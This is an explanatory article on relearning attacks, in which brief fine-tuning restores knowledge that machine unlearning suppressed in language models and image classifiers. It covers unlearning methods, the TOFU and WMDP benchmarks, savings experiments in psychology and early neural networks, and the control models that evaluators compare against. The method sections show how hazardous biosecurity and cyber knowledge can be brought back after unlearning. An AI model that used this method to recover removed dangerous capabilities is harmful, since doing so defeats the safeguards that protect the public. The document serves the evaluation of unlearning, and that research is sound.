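# Relearning attacks that restore unlearned knowledge through brief fine-tuning

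## What unlearning changes in a model and what a relearning test asks

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge it acquired from a chosen part of its training data. A relearning attack tries to bring that knowledge back by training the unlearned model a little further on a small amount of text. Evaluators use the same procedure as a relearning test to find out how thorough the unlearning was. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the dispute is over whether unlearning removes knowledge from such a model or only keeps the model from producing it.

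### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The computation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as spread over many weights and entangled with other knowledge that depends on the same weights. Nobody can find a fact in the weights and delete it like a row in a database.

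The loss is a number for how badly the model predicts a given text. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use the standard form, the average over the answer's tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token:

$$\ell(x,w)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}-\log p_w(a_i\mid q,a_{<i})$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights and $x$ for the question and answer together. A token that the model gives a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

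Training lowers the loss $L$, averaged over some examples, by gradient steps. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, $w \leftarrow w-\eta\nabla L(w)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the distance. Training a large model from scratch repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

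Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a far smaller data set. Developers use it to give a model a new style or speciality, or to improve its behaviour. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It keeps the model's own weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two long, thin matrices, giving $W+BA$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA pair of width 8 has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

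### Why developers unlearn instead of retraining

One motive for unlearning is privacy. Language models memorise parts of their training text, including personal details. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, interpret the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act as requiring developers to delete what a model learned from a person's data when that person asks. Maini and colleagues consider a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. A second motive is copyright, since a model that has memorised a novel can reproduce passages from it. The third is safety. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, so that a user who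 bypasses the model's refusals still gets nothing useful.

These motives lead to different forget sets (the data or facts whose influence unlearning is meant to remove). A deletion request covers specific documents. There is no complete list of hazardous knowledge, so Li and colleagues unlearn on a sample of papers from the field and rely on the effect spreading to the rest of the field.

The obvious way to make a model forget is to retrain it from scratch on the retain set, the data whose knowledge it should keep. Zhang and colleagues consider this the best approach in principle but often intractable, because training a large model is expensive and each new deletion request would require another run. Researchers have looked for shortcuts that give the same guarantee. SISA training, for example, splits the data into parts and saves intermediate copies of the model, so that a deletion requires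 repeating only some of the training, but Shankar and colleagues judge its overhead prohibitive for language models at their current scale. That leaves approximate unlearning, which fine-tunes the original model to resemble one that never saw the forget set.

### The standard methods

Five methods appear often in the literature on relearning. The average loss is $L_f$ on the forget set and $L_r$ on the retain set.

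Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary training loss and minimises $-L_f$, which makes the model steadily worse at predicting the forget set. The reasoning is that training lowered this loss, so raising it should roughly reverse what training did. Shankar and colleagues object that ascent takes a new path through weight space instead of retracing the old one. Ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show for a simple classifier that the gradient from an example does not shrink after the model has forgotten it, so the weights keep moving away from where they started and the model loses other abilities too.

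Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=-L_f+\lambda L_r$$

The second term penalises the model for losing what it should keep, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Maini and colleagues use equal weights.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) attacks the runaway push itself. Zhang and colleagues took it from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse answer, here the one to forget. With $p_0$ for the original model's probabilities, the objective is

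$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

averaged over questions $x$ and answers $y$ in the forget set. Its effect is easier to see in the gradient. If $r$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, the gradient for each example equals the gradient-ascent gradient times $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r=1$, the factor is 1, and NPO and gradient ascent take the same step. As the answer becomes less likely the factor shrinks: with $\beta=1$, an answer at a hundredth of its old probability counts for about 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero the factor stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In practice developers often add a retain loss here too.

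Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with their benchmark, works inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, its activations, for the next one to use. RMU picks a layer and trains the model so that text from the forget set produces something like random noise there, while other text produces the activations it always did. In the notation of Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, with $M_w(x)$ for the activations at the chosen layer, $M_0(x)$ for those of the original model and $u$ for a random vector, the objective is

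$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M_w(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M_w(x)-M_0(x)\rVert^2$$

where $c$ scales the noise and $\alpha$ weights the part that protects other knowledge.

SCRUB alternates between two kinds of step. One moves the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's by increasing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The other moves the predictions on the retain set back towards the original model's and lowers the ordinary loss on that set.

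Four of these objectives act on the model's output probabilities, and RMU acts on activations at a chosen layer. None measures what knowledge remains in the weights, so a low value on any of them shows only that the model now processes the forget set differently.

### Three benchmarks

Who's Harry Potter began as a 2023 study by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, and the task is to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. Their method differs from the five above because it gives the model something else to say. They first train a second copy of the model harder on the books. Wherever this copy rates a token higher than the original does, the token probably belongs to the books, and they mark it down in proportion:

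$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}})$$

The $v$ are the scores that the models give to each possible token, and ReLU keeps positive differences and sets negative ones to zero. The token with the highest resulting score becomes the new label. A dictionary replaces names and other telltale terms with generic ones, and the model unlearns through fine-tuning on the altered text. Later researchers have tried other methods on the same subject. Hu and colleagues score the outcome by whether a character's name appears in the model's answer, or by how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the book.

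A model learns about Harry Potter from reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedias as well as from the novels, and Maini and colleagues doubt that forgetting so famous a subject has a clear meaning. Their benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), avoids this problem by using invented people. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote biographies of 200 fictitious authors from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, with 20 questions and answers for each author. The evaluator fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then has it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data, the evaluator knows exactly what there is to forget.

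TOFU's measure of forgetting is stricter than a count of wrong answers. For each question, it compares the probability the model gives to several false answers with the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios with that of a model trained only on the other authors. Forgetting counts as good when the test finds no significant difference between the two models. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning, but it is an artificial case in which the model learned the facts late and from a single source.

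WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests knowledge that models acquire in ordinary training, using 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and left out the most sensitive material, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would help spread it. Li and colleagues use research papers from the PubMed database as the forget set for biology and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub for cybersecurity, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. They measure chemistry knowledge but do not try to unlearn it, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss in general ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this arrangement of forget and retain sets in its experiments. The unlearning method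 has no access to the test questions. A good result is WMDP accuracy near 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, with little change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

### The test in four steps

A relearning test takes the unlearned model one stage further than these benchmarks do.

1. Train a model on data that include the forget set, or take one that a developer has already trained. Check that this original model can answer the questions in the target set, the forgotten facts on which the test will measure recovery.
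2. Apply an unlearning method, and check that the unlearned model now fails on the same questions.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the relearning set, with the ordinary loss and for a limited number of steps.
4. Put the target questions to the model again, and compare its score with the scores of the original and the unlearned model.

If the relearning set contains the tested answers, fine-tuning on it may simply teach them again, so a good score is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. Hu and colleagues therefore choose relearning text that could not supply the answers on its own. For example, an evaluator might fine-tune the model on questions about the birthplace and parents of one of TOFU's invented authors, then test it on questions about her awards.

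Two groups outside the developer can fine-tune a model. Anybody with enough computing power can download a model with open weights and fine-tune it. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and gets access to the adjusted model without holding its weights. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker of either kind, who has neither the original model nor the complete forget set. The person fine-tuning need not intend an attack, since a customer with harmless data and an ordinary purpose fine-tunes the model in the same way.

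Li and colleagues leave this attack outside their threat model. They argue that a company that keeps its weights private can always unlearn immediately before serving the model, after any customer's fine-tuning. This is reasonable for a hosted service if the company repeats the unlearning for each customer's version and the customer cannot fine-tune afterwards. The argument does not apply to open weights, because the developer has no control over the model after releasing it.

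### Suppression and removal

Knowledge is suppressed if it remains in the weights but the model does not show it, and removed if it is no longer in the weights. Shankar and colleagues add a middle stage, in which weakened traces of the knowledge survive. They use "true forgetting" only for a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set. Ordinary questions cannot distinguish these cases, because a model may give the same useless reply whether it suppresses the answer or lacks it.

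Fine-tuning can sometimes distinguish knowledge that was removed from knowledge that was only suppressed. If the relearning set leaves out the target answers and the model still produces them afterwards, the information most likely came from the weights. The model may also have worked out a forgotten fact from facts it kept, or become better at guessing among four options, so careful evaluators give the same fine-tuning to a model never trained on the target information and compare the results. They also need to check the starting score, because an unlearned model that avoids the right option can score below 25 percent on WMDP. Since random guessing scores about 25 percent, a rise back to that level is not evidence of knowledge.

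When the comparison rules out these explanations, the return of the answers is good evidence that unlearning had only suppressed them. Other parts of the forget set may have been erased, and a user who can only type prompts may be unable to recover any of it.

A failed attempt to restore the knowledge is weaker evidence than a successful one, because longer fine-tuning or data closer to the target might have worked. Maini and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Thudi and colleagues that in certain scenarios no audit can establish whether unlearning took place, even with a record of the whole training run. An evaluator can show that knowledge remained in a model, but can report its removal only as consistent with the tests so far.

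## Faster relearning as a sign of memory in people and small neural networks

Psychologists faced the problem of detecting knowledge that direct questions fail to reveal a century before anyone tried to make a language model forget. In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed having the learner relearn the same material and measuring how much work the first learning had saved. Experimenters in the 1970s turned this idea into a controlled test. In the 1980s, researchers working with small neural networks found that retraining a network on some of the items it has lost can also restore items left out of the retraining.

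### Ebbinghaus's method of savings

Roediger (1985) retells an example from Ebbinghaus's *Memory*. Someone learns a poem by heart and half a year later cannot recall any of it, even with effort. A recall test would score their memory of the poem at zero. But if they relearn it in fewer trials than it took the first time, some trace of the poem must have lasted.

Ebbinghaus worked mostly with series of nonsense syllables. He counted the trials, or the time, that he needed to learn a series, waited, and then relearned the same series. If the first learning takes effort $L$ and the relearning takes effort $R$, the savings are

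$$S=\frac{L-R}{L}$$

A series that took 20 minutes to learn and 15 minutes to relearn gives savings of 25 percent. SuperMemo, a company that sells language courses, reports Ebbinghaus's own savings as 58 percent after 20 minutes, 34 percent after a day and 21 percent after 31 days. Ebbinghaus described the decline with the formula $b=100k/((\log t)^c+k)$, where $b$ is the savings in percent, $t$ is the time since the first learning, and $k$ and $c$ are constants. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. In a later replication, one person spent 70 hours learning and relearning, at intervals from 20 minutes to 31 days, with similar results.

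Relearning can also go faster because people get better at learning nonsense syllables with practice, so a second session may be quicker even with a series they have never seen. Ebbinghaus knew this and practised for a long time before he started the experiment. A more reliable precaution is to compare how fast people relearn old material with how fast they learn new material of the same kind in the same session, as the American psychologist Thomas Nelson did from 1971.

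### Items that people could neither recall nor recognise

Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, describe Nelson's procedure. People learn pairs of a number and a noun, such as 17 and QUEEN, and later try to recall the noun for each number. The experimenter then shows them some of the pairs they missed unchanged, and shuffles the numbers and nouns of the rest into new pairs. The numbers and nouns are equally familiar in both groups, so any advantage in relearning the unchanged pairs must come from memory of the pairing itself. In 1978, Nelson found this advantage even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognised.

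Groninger and Groninger suspected that Nelson's design favoured savings over recognition. His participants had learned the pairs through recall tests, and he measured savings by recall too, but they had not practised the format of the recognition test. Groninger and Groninger therefore trained 35 students by recognition instead. The students studied 20 number-noun pairs until they had picked each noun correctly once from five options, without calling the choice a guess. Two to four weeks later, they took a recall test twice and then matched all 20 numbers with all 20 nouns on a sheet. Among the pairs that a student failed on every test, the experimenter kept about half the same and re-paired the others. Each student then studied the list once more.

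After that single study pass, students recalled 38.3 percent of the unchanged pairs within eight seconds, compared with 25.3 percent of the re-paired ones. On a recognition test, the scores were 46.0 and 33.7 percent. Without a time limit on recall, the difference shrank to 7 points and was barely statistically significant. The advantage was much larger for pairs that students had recognised but not recalled, at 60 percent compared with 27.3 percent, though there were only 84 such pairs. These results fit the idea that memory traces vary in strength and affect an ordinary test only above some threshold, so that one more study pass lifts many weak traces over it.

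Groninger and Groninger also consider that students may relearn a pair faster by rediscovering how they first linked it. A student who linked 49 with MONEY through the gold rush of 1849 may forget that link, then find it again on seeing the pair. This could speed relearning even if the pair itself had left no trace. Random re-pairing makes it unlikely that the old pairs were simply easier to link, so under either explanation something had lasted from the first session.

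Their "savings" is a difference in accuracy after equal study, while Ebbinghaus's is the share of effort saved. Evaluators can use either measure for an unlearned model. In both experiments the learner sees the forgotten item again, so the only evidence of memory is the comparison with something learned for the first time, such as a score of 38.3 percent against 25.3 percent.

### Recovery of items left out of retraining

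Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported in 1986 that retraining a damaged Boltzmann machine on some of the items it had learned also improved its performance on items left out of the retraining. A Boltzmann machine is a network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the other units. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave the first analysis of the effect and demonstrated it in a more conventional network.

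Hinton and Plaut's network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. They trained it on 100 associations, each linking one random string of ten zeros and ones to another. After 1,300 passes through the set, the network had learned all of them perfectly. They then trained it for 400 passes on five new random associations, which disturbed the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. In the early passes of retraining, the other 50 improved very nearly as much as the 50 being retrained. The result held when they retrained on only 10 and left out 90.

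The strings were random, so the network could not have worked out the missing outputs from a pattern in the retrained ones. Hinton and Plaut attribute the recovery to the associations sharing the same weights. Retraining on some of them pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values, which helps the network recall the others.

Hinton and Plaut gave every connection two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decays towards zero, and the network used their sum. Briefly rehearsing a few old associations set the fast weights to values that cancelled the changes that later learning had made to the slow ones. The old associations came back for a while, and the new ones returned when the fast weights decayed. Hinton and Plaut compare this to sharpening a blurred photograph, where a correction estimated from one picture also sharpens others taken with the same badly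 focused camera. Their analysis applies equally to a network with ordinary weights, so recovery does not depend on having two weights per connection.

### A worked example with two weights

A made-up network with two weights illustrates the mechanism. Its output for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. It has learned two facts, with inputs $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0.6,0.8)$, both of length 1, and the weights $w^*$ give the correct output for each. Forgetting then changes the weights to $w^*+d$. The error on $b$ is now $b\cdot d$, whatever the correct output was.

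Training on $a$ alone lowers the squared error $(a\cdot d)^2$. The gradient of this error is $2(a\cdot d)\,a$, so every step moves the weights along $a$ and in no other direction. When the error on $a$ reaches zero, training has removed the part of the displacement along $a$ and left the rest:

$$d'=d-(a\cdot d)\,a$$

If $d=(1,1)$, the error on $b$ is $0.6+0.8=1.4$ before the retraining. Training on $a$ leaves $d'=(0,1)$ and reduces the error on $b$ to 0.8, although the retraining did not include $b$. If $d=(1,-1)$, the two parts of the error on $b$ nearly cancel at the start, giving $0.6-0.8=-0.2$. Training on $a$ removes the first part, so the size of the error grows from 0.2 to 0.8.

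On average, retraining on one fact reduces the error on the other. Suppose the two components of $d$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error on $b$ is $\sigma^2(0.36+0.64)=\sigma^2$ before retraining and $0.64\,\sigma^2$ afterwards. This 36 percent drop equals the squared cosine of the angle between the inputs, $(a\cdot b)^2=0.6^2$. If the inputs are orthogonal (at right angles), the cosine is zero and retraining on one fact doesn't change the error on the other.

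Unlearning methods move the weights in particular directions rather than at random. Gradient ascent on both facts, for example, moves them along the inputs $a$ and $b$. If the damage is $d=a+b=(1.6,0.8)$, training on $a$ reduces the error on $b$ from 1.6 to 0.64. The squared error falls by 84 percent, far more than the average for random damage, because much of the damage to $b$ came from the push along $a$. Ascent can also drive the two outputs in opposite directions. With $d=a-b$, training on $a$ increases the size of the error on $b$ from 0.4 to 0.64. The average squared error over these two cases still falls by about 70 percent. If the inputs are orthogonal, training on $a$ again gives no recovery on $b$, because none of the damage to $b$ lies along $a$.

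The linear example suggests that relearning can work on one target set and fail on another in the same model if the two sets overlap to different degrees with the relearning set. Language models are not linear, and nonlinear explanations add to this one.

### From two facts to many

Small transfers between associations add up when there are many of them. Hinton and Plaut calculated how much a small step of retraining on one association improves another, as a share of what direct retraining would achieve. For random inputs of zeros and ones in a network without hidden units, the expected share is 0.25, which is again the squared cosine, since the cosine between two such inputs is about 0.5. Suppose 50 of 100 associations get one small step each, and one unit is the improvement from a direct step. An association outside the retraining set then gains $50\times0.25=12.5$ units, and one inside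 it gains $1+49\times0.25=13.25$, so the outside association improves 94% as much. This explains why the two halves improved almost equally at the start. The transfer fades as retraining continues, because the steps remove the part of the displacement that the associations share.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved more general results for linear networks and named the effect "free-lunch learning". A network with $n$ weights learns two sets of associations, with $n_1+n_2\le n$. Random noise of equal strength in every direction then displaces the weights, and the network fully relearns the second set, of size $n_2$. In the terms of the worked example, relearning removes the displacement along $n_2$ directions. Random noise spreads its squared length evenly over $n$ directions, so the expected squared error on the first set falls by the fraction

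$$\frac{n_2}{n}$$

In 1,000 simulated networks with 100 weights and 50 associations in each set, the average improvement was about half, as the formula predicts. The chance of some improvement is always above 50 percent. It is 68 percent with two weights and one association in each set, and it approaches 100 percent as the network grows, provided both sets grow in proportion to the number of weights.

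The effect weakens as a network gains spare capacity. Relearning 90 associations removes 90 percent of the error on the others in a network with 100 weights, but only 9 percent in a network with 1,000. A language model has billions of weights and a relearning set may have only a few hundred examples, so the formula would predict almost no recovery if unlearning acted like random noise. Strong recovery in a language model suggests either that the unlearning damage is in directions that the relearning set shares with the target facts, or that the model's knowledge is far more interrelated than random vectors are.

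Recovery can come from structure shared by the two sets rather than from memory. If both sets follow the same smooth rule and contain enough examples to determine it, a network that learns one set will also do well on the other. Stone and Jupp call this generalisation and distinguish it from free-lunch learning, which does not require the sets to resemble each other. They also show that when each set is large enough to determine all the weights and the two solutions are close together, training on one set reduces the error on the other even in a network that never learned either. A relearning test therefore needs a never-trained model for comparison, because such a model would improve in both cases.

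Stone and Jupp's theory also covers a control in which the displaced network learns $n_2$ new random associations instead of relearning the old ones. The expected recovery of the first set is then smaller. Learning the new associations also reverses the part of the displacement that lies along their inputs, but it adds fresh error because the old solution does not satisfy them. This prediction parallels Nelson's finding that people did better on unchanged pairs than on re-paired ones.

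### When stored facts get worse under retraining

All these results assume random noise. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, replaced it with decay, in which every weight shrinks towards zero by the same factor. This reversed the effect, so that relearning one set made the network worse on the other, on average. They proved this for linear networks and found the same in simulations with 100 inputs and two sets of 50 associations. The harm grew with the square of the fraction by which each weight had shrunk.

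The two-weight network also illustrates this. The correct output for $a$ is 1, and the correct output for $b$ is either 1 or −1, with equal odds. The weights that solve both facts are $(1,0.5)$ in the first case and $(1,-2)$ in the second. Halving them halves every output, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on $b$ in either case. Retraining on $a$ restores the first weight to 1. The squared error on $b$ then drops to 0.04 in the first case and rises to 0.64 in the second, an average of 0.34. It rises in the second case because the first weight again contributes fully to $b$'s output, while the second weight, which has to offset it, is still at half its original value.

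Yet nothing is missing from the halved network, since doubling both weights would restore every answer exactly. An evaluator who retrained it on $a$, tested $b$ and found no improvement would be wrong to conclude that $b$ was gone. The result of a relearning test depends on both what is left in the weights and how the damage relates to the relearning set.

### Training on an unrelated task

Even training on new material can help these networks recover old associations. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) used a network the same size as Hinton and Plaut's and the same kind of random associations. After the network learned 100 associations, they disturbed its weights and trained it for 50 passes on five associations it had never seen. They repeated this 380 times with different combinations of disturbance and new material.

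When the disturbance came from learning another task, performance on the first task was better after one pass in 241 of the 380 runs (63 percent), but after the fifth pass fewer than half the runs were still better. When the disturbance was a random shift of about the same size, 248 runs were better after one pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes. These counts show only the direction of the change, not how much of the first task came back.

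Harvey and Stone explain the improvement by geometry. Let $A$ be the weights that solve the first task, $B$ the disturbed weights at distance $r$ from $A$, and $C$ the weights that solve the new task. If training moves the weights in a straight line from $B$ towards $C$, it first brings them closer to $A$ whenever

$$(C-A)\cdot(B-A)<r^2$$

In a high-dimensional space, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so the left side is small and the condition holds unless $C$ is very far away. For a given distance to $C$, the probability of initial recovery approaches 1 as the number of weights grows.

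The simulated network had about 2,000 connection weights, and 63 percent is well below certainty. Harvey and Stone attribute this to their simplified assumptions, since training rarely follows a straight line, many different weight settings solve the new task, and a disturbance caused by learning does not point in a random direction. They also report Hinton's suggestion that training on the new task may merely make the network's outputs less extreme, which would lower the average squared error on a badly disturbed task without restoring any particular association. The experiment cannot distinguish this from true recovery, because any fall in error counts as an improvement. Testing for specific answers would be less open to this objection.

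### Tests in people

Hinton and Plaut knew of no well-controlled study of the effect in people, but they predicted that a good experiment could detect it. They expected two obstacles. With enough training, networks tend to store unrelated items on different units, so relearning some items would do little to restore the others. Freshly relearned answers might also interfere with recall of the others on a test, hiding a real gain.

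James Stone, Nicola Hunkin and A. Hornby ran such an experiment in 2001. As Stone and Jupp describe it, participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, had time to forget them, and then relearned some of them. Their memory of the remaining positions improved too. Training on material that participants had not learned before, as in a control group, corresponds to the new associations in Stone and Jupp's theory, which predicts less recovery in that condition. Letter positions on one keyboard are a good candidate for the effect, since a person probably stores them together. Each key also holds only one letter, so a participant who relearns half the layout has fewer places to consider for the rest.

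Stone and Jupp count two treatment studies of surface dyslexia, a reading disorder, as further support. But Paul Atkins found no such recovery in a study of people in 2001. Older memory research on part-set cueing inhibition even suggests the opposite, since people who see part of a list they have learned recall less of the rest. The position of the cues seems to matter, because people remembered a row of words better when the cue words kept their original places than when they were moved. Differences in materials, and between recall and recognition tests, may explain part of the conflict. The evidence for savings in people is considerably firmer than the evidence that relearning some items restores others.

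Modelling studies also differ on the size of the effect. Atkins and Jaap Murre studied the recovery of unrehearsed items in networks in 1998, and Stone and Jupp describe the effects found in that study and in Hinton and Plaut's work as usually small and short-lived. Stone and Jupp's own theorems allow lasting and, in favourable cases, complete recovery, but only for linear networks that relearn the second set in full. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* gives a reason to expect recovery to vary between networks too. In a simulated network that maps written words to meanings, how far recovery spread to untreated words depended considerably on where the damage was.

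### Recovery before a document returns

In 2024, Yanlai Yang and colleagues found an effect in language models that they call anticipatory recovery. They fine-tuned models on a series of documents, one at a time, and repeatedly went through the series in the same order. As expected, the model partly forgot each document while it trained on the others. After enough rounds, however, its loss on a document began to fall shortly before that document's next turn. The effect was stronger in larger models.

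This result depends on the order of training. The model had repeatedly seen the documents in the same order, so training on the others regularly preceded each document's return, whereas the associations in the earlier experiments had no fixed sequence. Developers have seldom trained on a document in such a cycle before unlearning it, so anticipatory recovery is unlikely to explain most relearning results. But it does show that a language model can regain performance on a text while training on other texts, even when no unlearning method has been applied.

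## Choosing the models to compare with

A higher score after fine-tuning does not by itself show that knowledge survived unlearning, since the model may have learned the answers from the relearning set or become better at guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option answers 46 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Fine-tuning that gave a model this habit would raise its accuracy by about 20 points without teaching it any biology.

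### The same fine-tuning for three models

The evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model, the original model and a third model on the same relearning set, with the same learning rate, number of steps and order of examples. The third model is trained with the same recipe as the original but without the forget set, so fine-tuning it shows how far the relearning set alone can raise the score. The original model still has the knowledge, so its score after fine-tuning shows whether the process leaves that knowledge intact.

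The accuracies in this table are made up. They are percentages on four-option questions, before and after fine-tuning.

| Unlearned | Never-trained | Original | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 → 62 | 26 → 29 | 70 → 69 | Knowledge survived the unlearning |
| 27 → 62 | 26 → 61 | 70 → 72 | The fine-tuning taught the answers, or a way to guess them |
| 27 → 28 | 26 → 28 | 70 → 69 | No sign of surviving knowledge in a test of this strength |
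| 27 → 28 | 26 → 27 | 70 → 31 | The fine-tuning destroys such knowledge, so the test could not have detected it |
| 27 → 28 | 26 → 61 | 70 → 72 | The unlearned model resists learning, and the knowledge may or may not remain |

An evaluator who tested only the unlearned model could not tell the top two cases apart. Even if the never-trained model improves just as much, the unlearned model may still have kept some of the knowledge, because what the fine-tuning taught could mask it. Using a relearning set with less information about the answers, or comparing the models after the first few steps, might reveal the surviving knowledge.

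Comparing with the original model matters most when the unlearned model fails to improve. Too high a learning rate can wipe out knowledge that a model had at the start. An evaluator who didn't see the original model drop from 70 to 31 percent would wrongly credit the unlearning method for the unlearned model's failure to improve.

### Recovery from the retain set in image classifiers

Retraining a large language model for every test costs too much, but training a small image classifier takes about three hours on one graphics card. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) could therefore compare each unlearned classifier with a model that had never been trained on the data to be forgotten. They used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

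For the forget set, the researchers chose 500 atypical images from the 5,000 airplane photographs. They trained the original model for 300 passes through all the images, then applied twelve unlearning methods to it. They also trained a model from the same starting weights on only the other 49,500 images. In the most demanding version of the test, they then trained every model for ten more passes through those 49,500 images.

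Before this fine-tuning, the never-trained model labelled slightly fewer than half of the forgotten images correctly, and several unlearned models scored about the same. Fine-tuning barely changed the never-trained model's score, but models unlearned with three of the methods then labelled nearly every forgotten image correctly. The three methods were SCRUB; circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on the forget set no longer resemble the original ones; and random relabelling, which trains the model on random labels for the forgotten images. These models must have recovered the correct labels from information left in their weights rather than from the retain set, because fine-tuning on the same retain images left the never-trained model near 50 percent.

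Before fine-tuning, SCRUB had matched retraining in accuracy on the forget set, so that measure did not predict the recovery. Recovery was smaller for methods that had moved the weights further from their original values.

The result depends on the choice of atypical images. Typical airplanes look like the thousands of other airplanes in the training data, so a model labels them correctly whether or not it was trained on them. When Siddiqui and colleagues used typical images as the forget set, the never-trained model scored almost 100 percent before any relearning, so the comparison could not reveal a difference. A random selection gave much the same result, because most images in a class are typical. For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to keep only target questions that the never-trained model gets wrong.

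Siddiqui and colleagues also added 10 or 100 of the forgotten images to the fine-tuning data and measured accuracy on forgotten images they had left out. Models unlearned with the vulnerable methods again recovered almost completely. The never-trained model's score rose slightly as more images were added, presumably because seeing some unusual airplanes helps a model recognise others. When the 500 forgotten images came from all ten classes, this rise disappeared, and the never-trained model stayed far below the unlearned ones. The run without any forgotten images is the strongest evidence, because its fine-tuning teaches the model the least about them.

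Images the model had trained on worked better for relearning than new ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a SCRUB model on CIFAR-10's test images instead of the retain set, it recovered less, especially with few or no forgotten images in the mix. The attack would therefore be weaker without access to the training data.

They ran each experiment only once and report no error bars, saying the differences were already large. A jump from 50 to nearly 100 percent is unlikely to be chance, and they found the same pattern with a larger network and with CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. But the effect may not be as large in language models. When *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested language models, fine-tuning on retained data alone brought back little, and a mixture of forgotten and retained data brought back the most.

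### Language models trained on filtered data

For a large language model, the closest available substitute for a model never trained on the subject is often one whose developer filtered the subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One used unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8 percent of the total. They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, so they had counterparts to the original, never-trained and unlearned models.

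The researchers then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's forget set for biology, for two passes and up to 10,000 steps, a total of 305 million tokens. They ran the attack twice adjusting all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards added after training.

Since this text covers the filtered subject, even a model with no knowledge of the subject could learn it from the text, so the comparison is of how quickly each model learns. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology better isolates surviving knowledge. With the same settings, this fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, while the model with circuit breaking quickly regained its knowledge. As in the image experiment, data without the answers restored them in the unlearned model but had no effect on the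 reference.

Comparing with a filtered model can also reveal score gains that have nothing to do with knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every WMDP biology question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together and is scored on the probability it gives each answer separately. An attack on the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores considerably but failed in the version that scored answers separately. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

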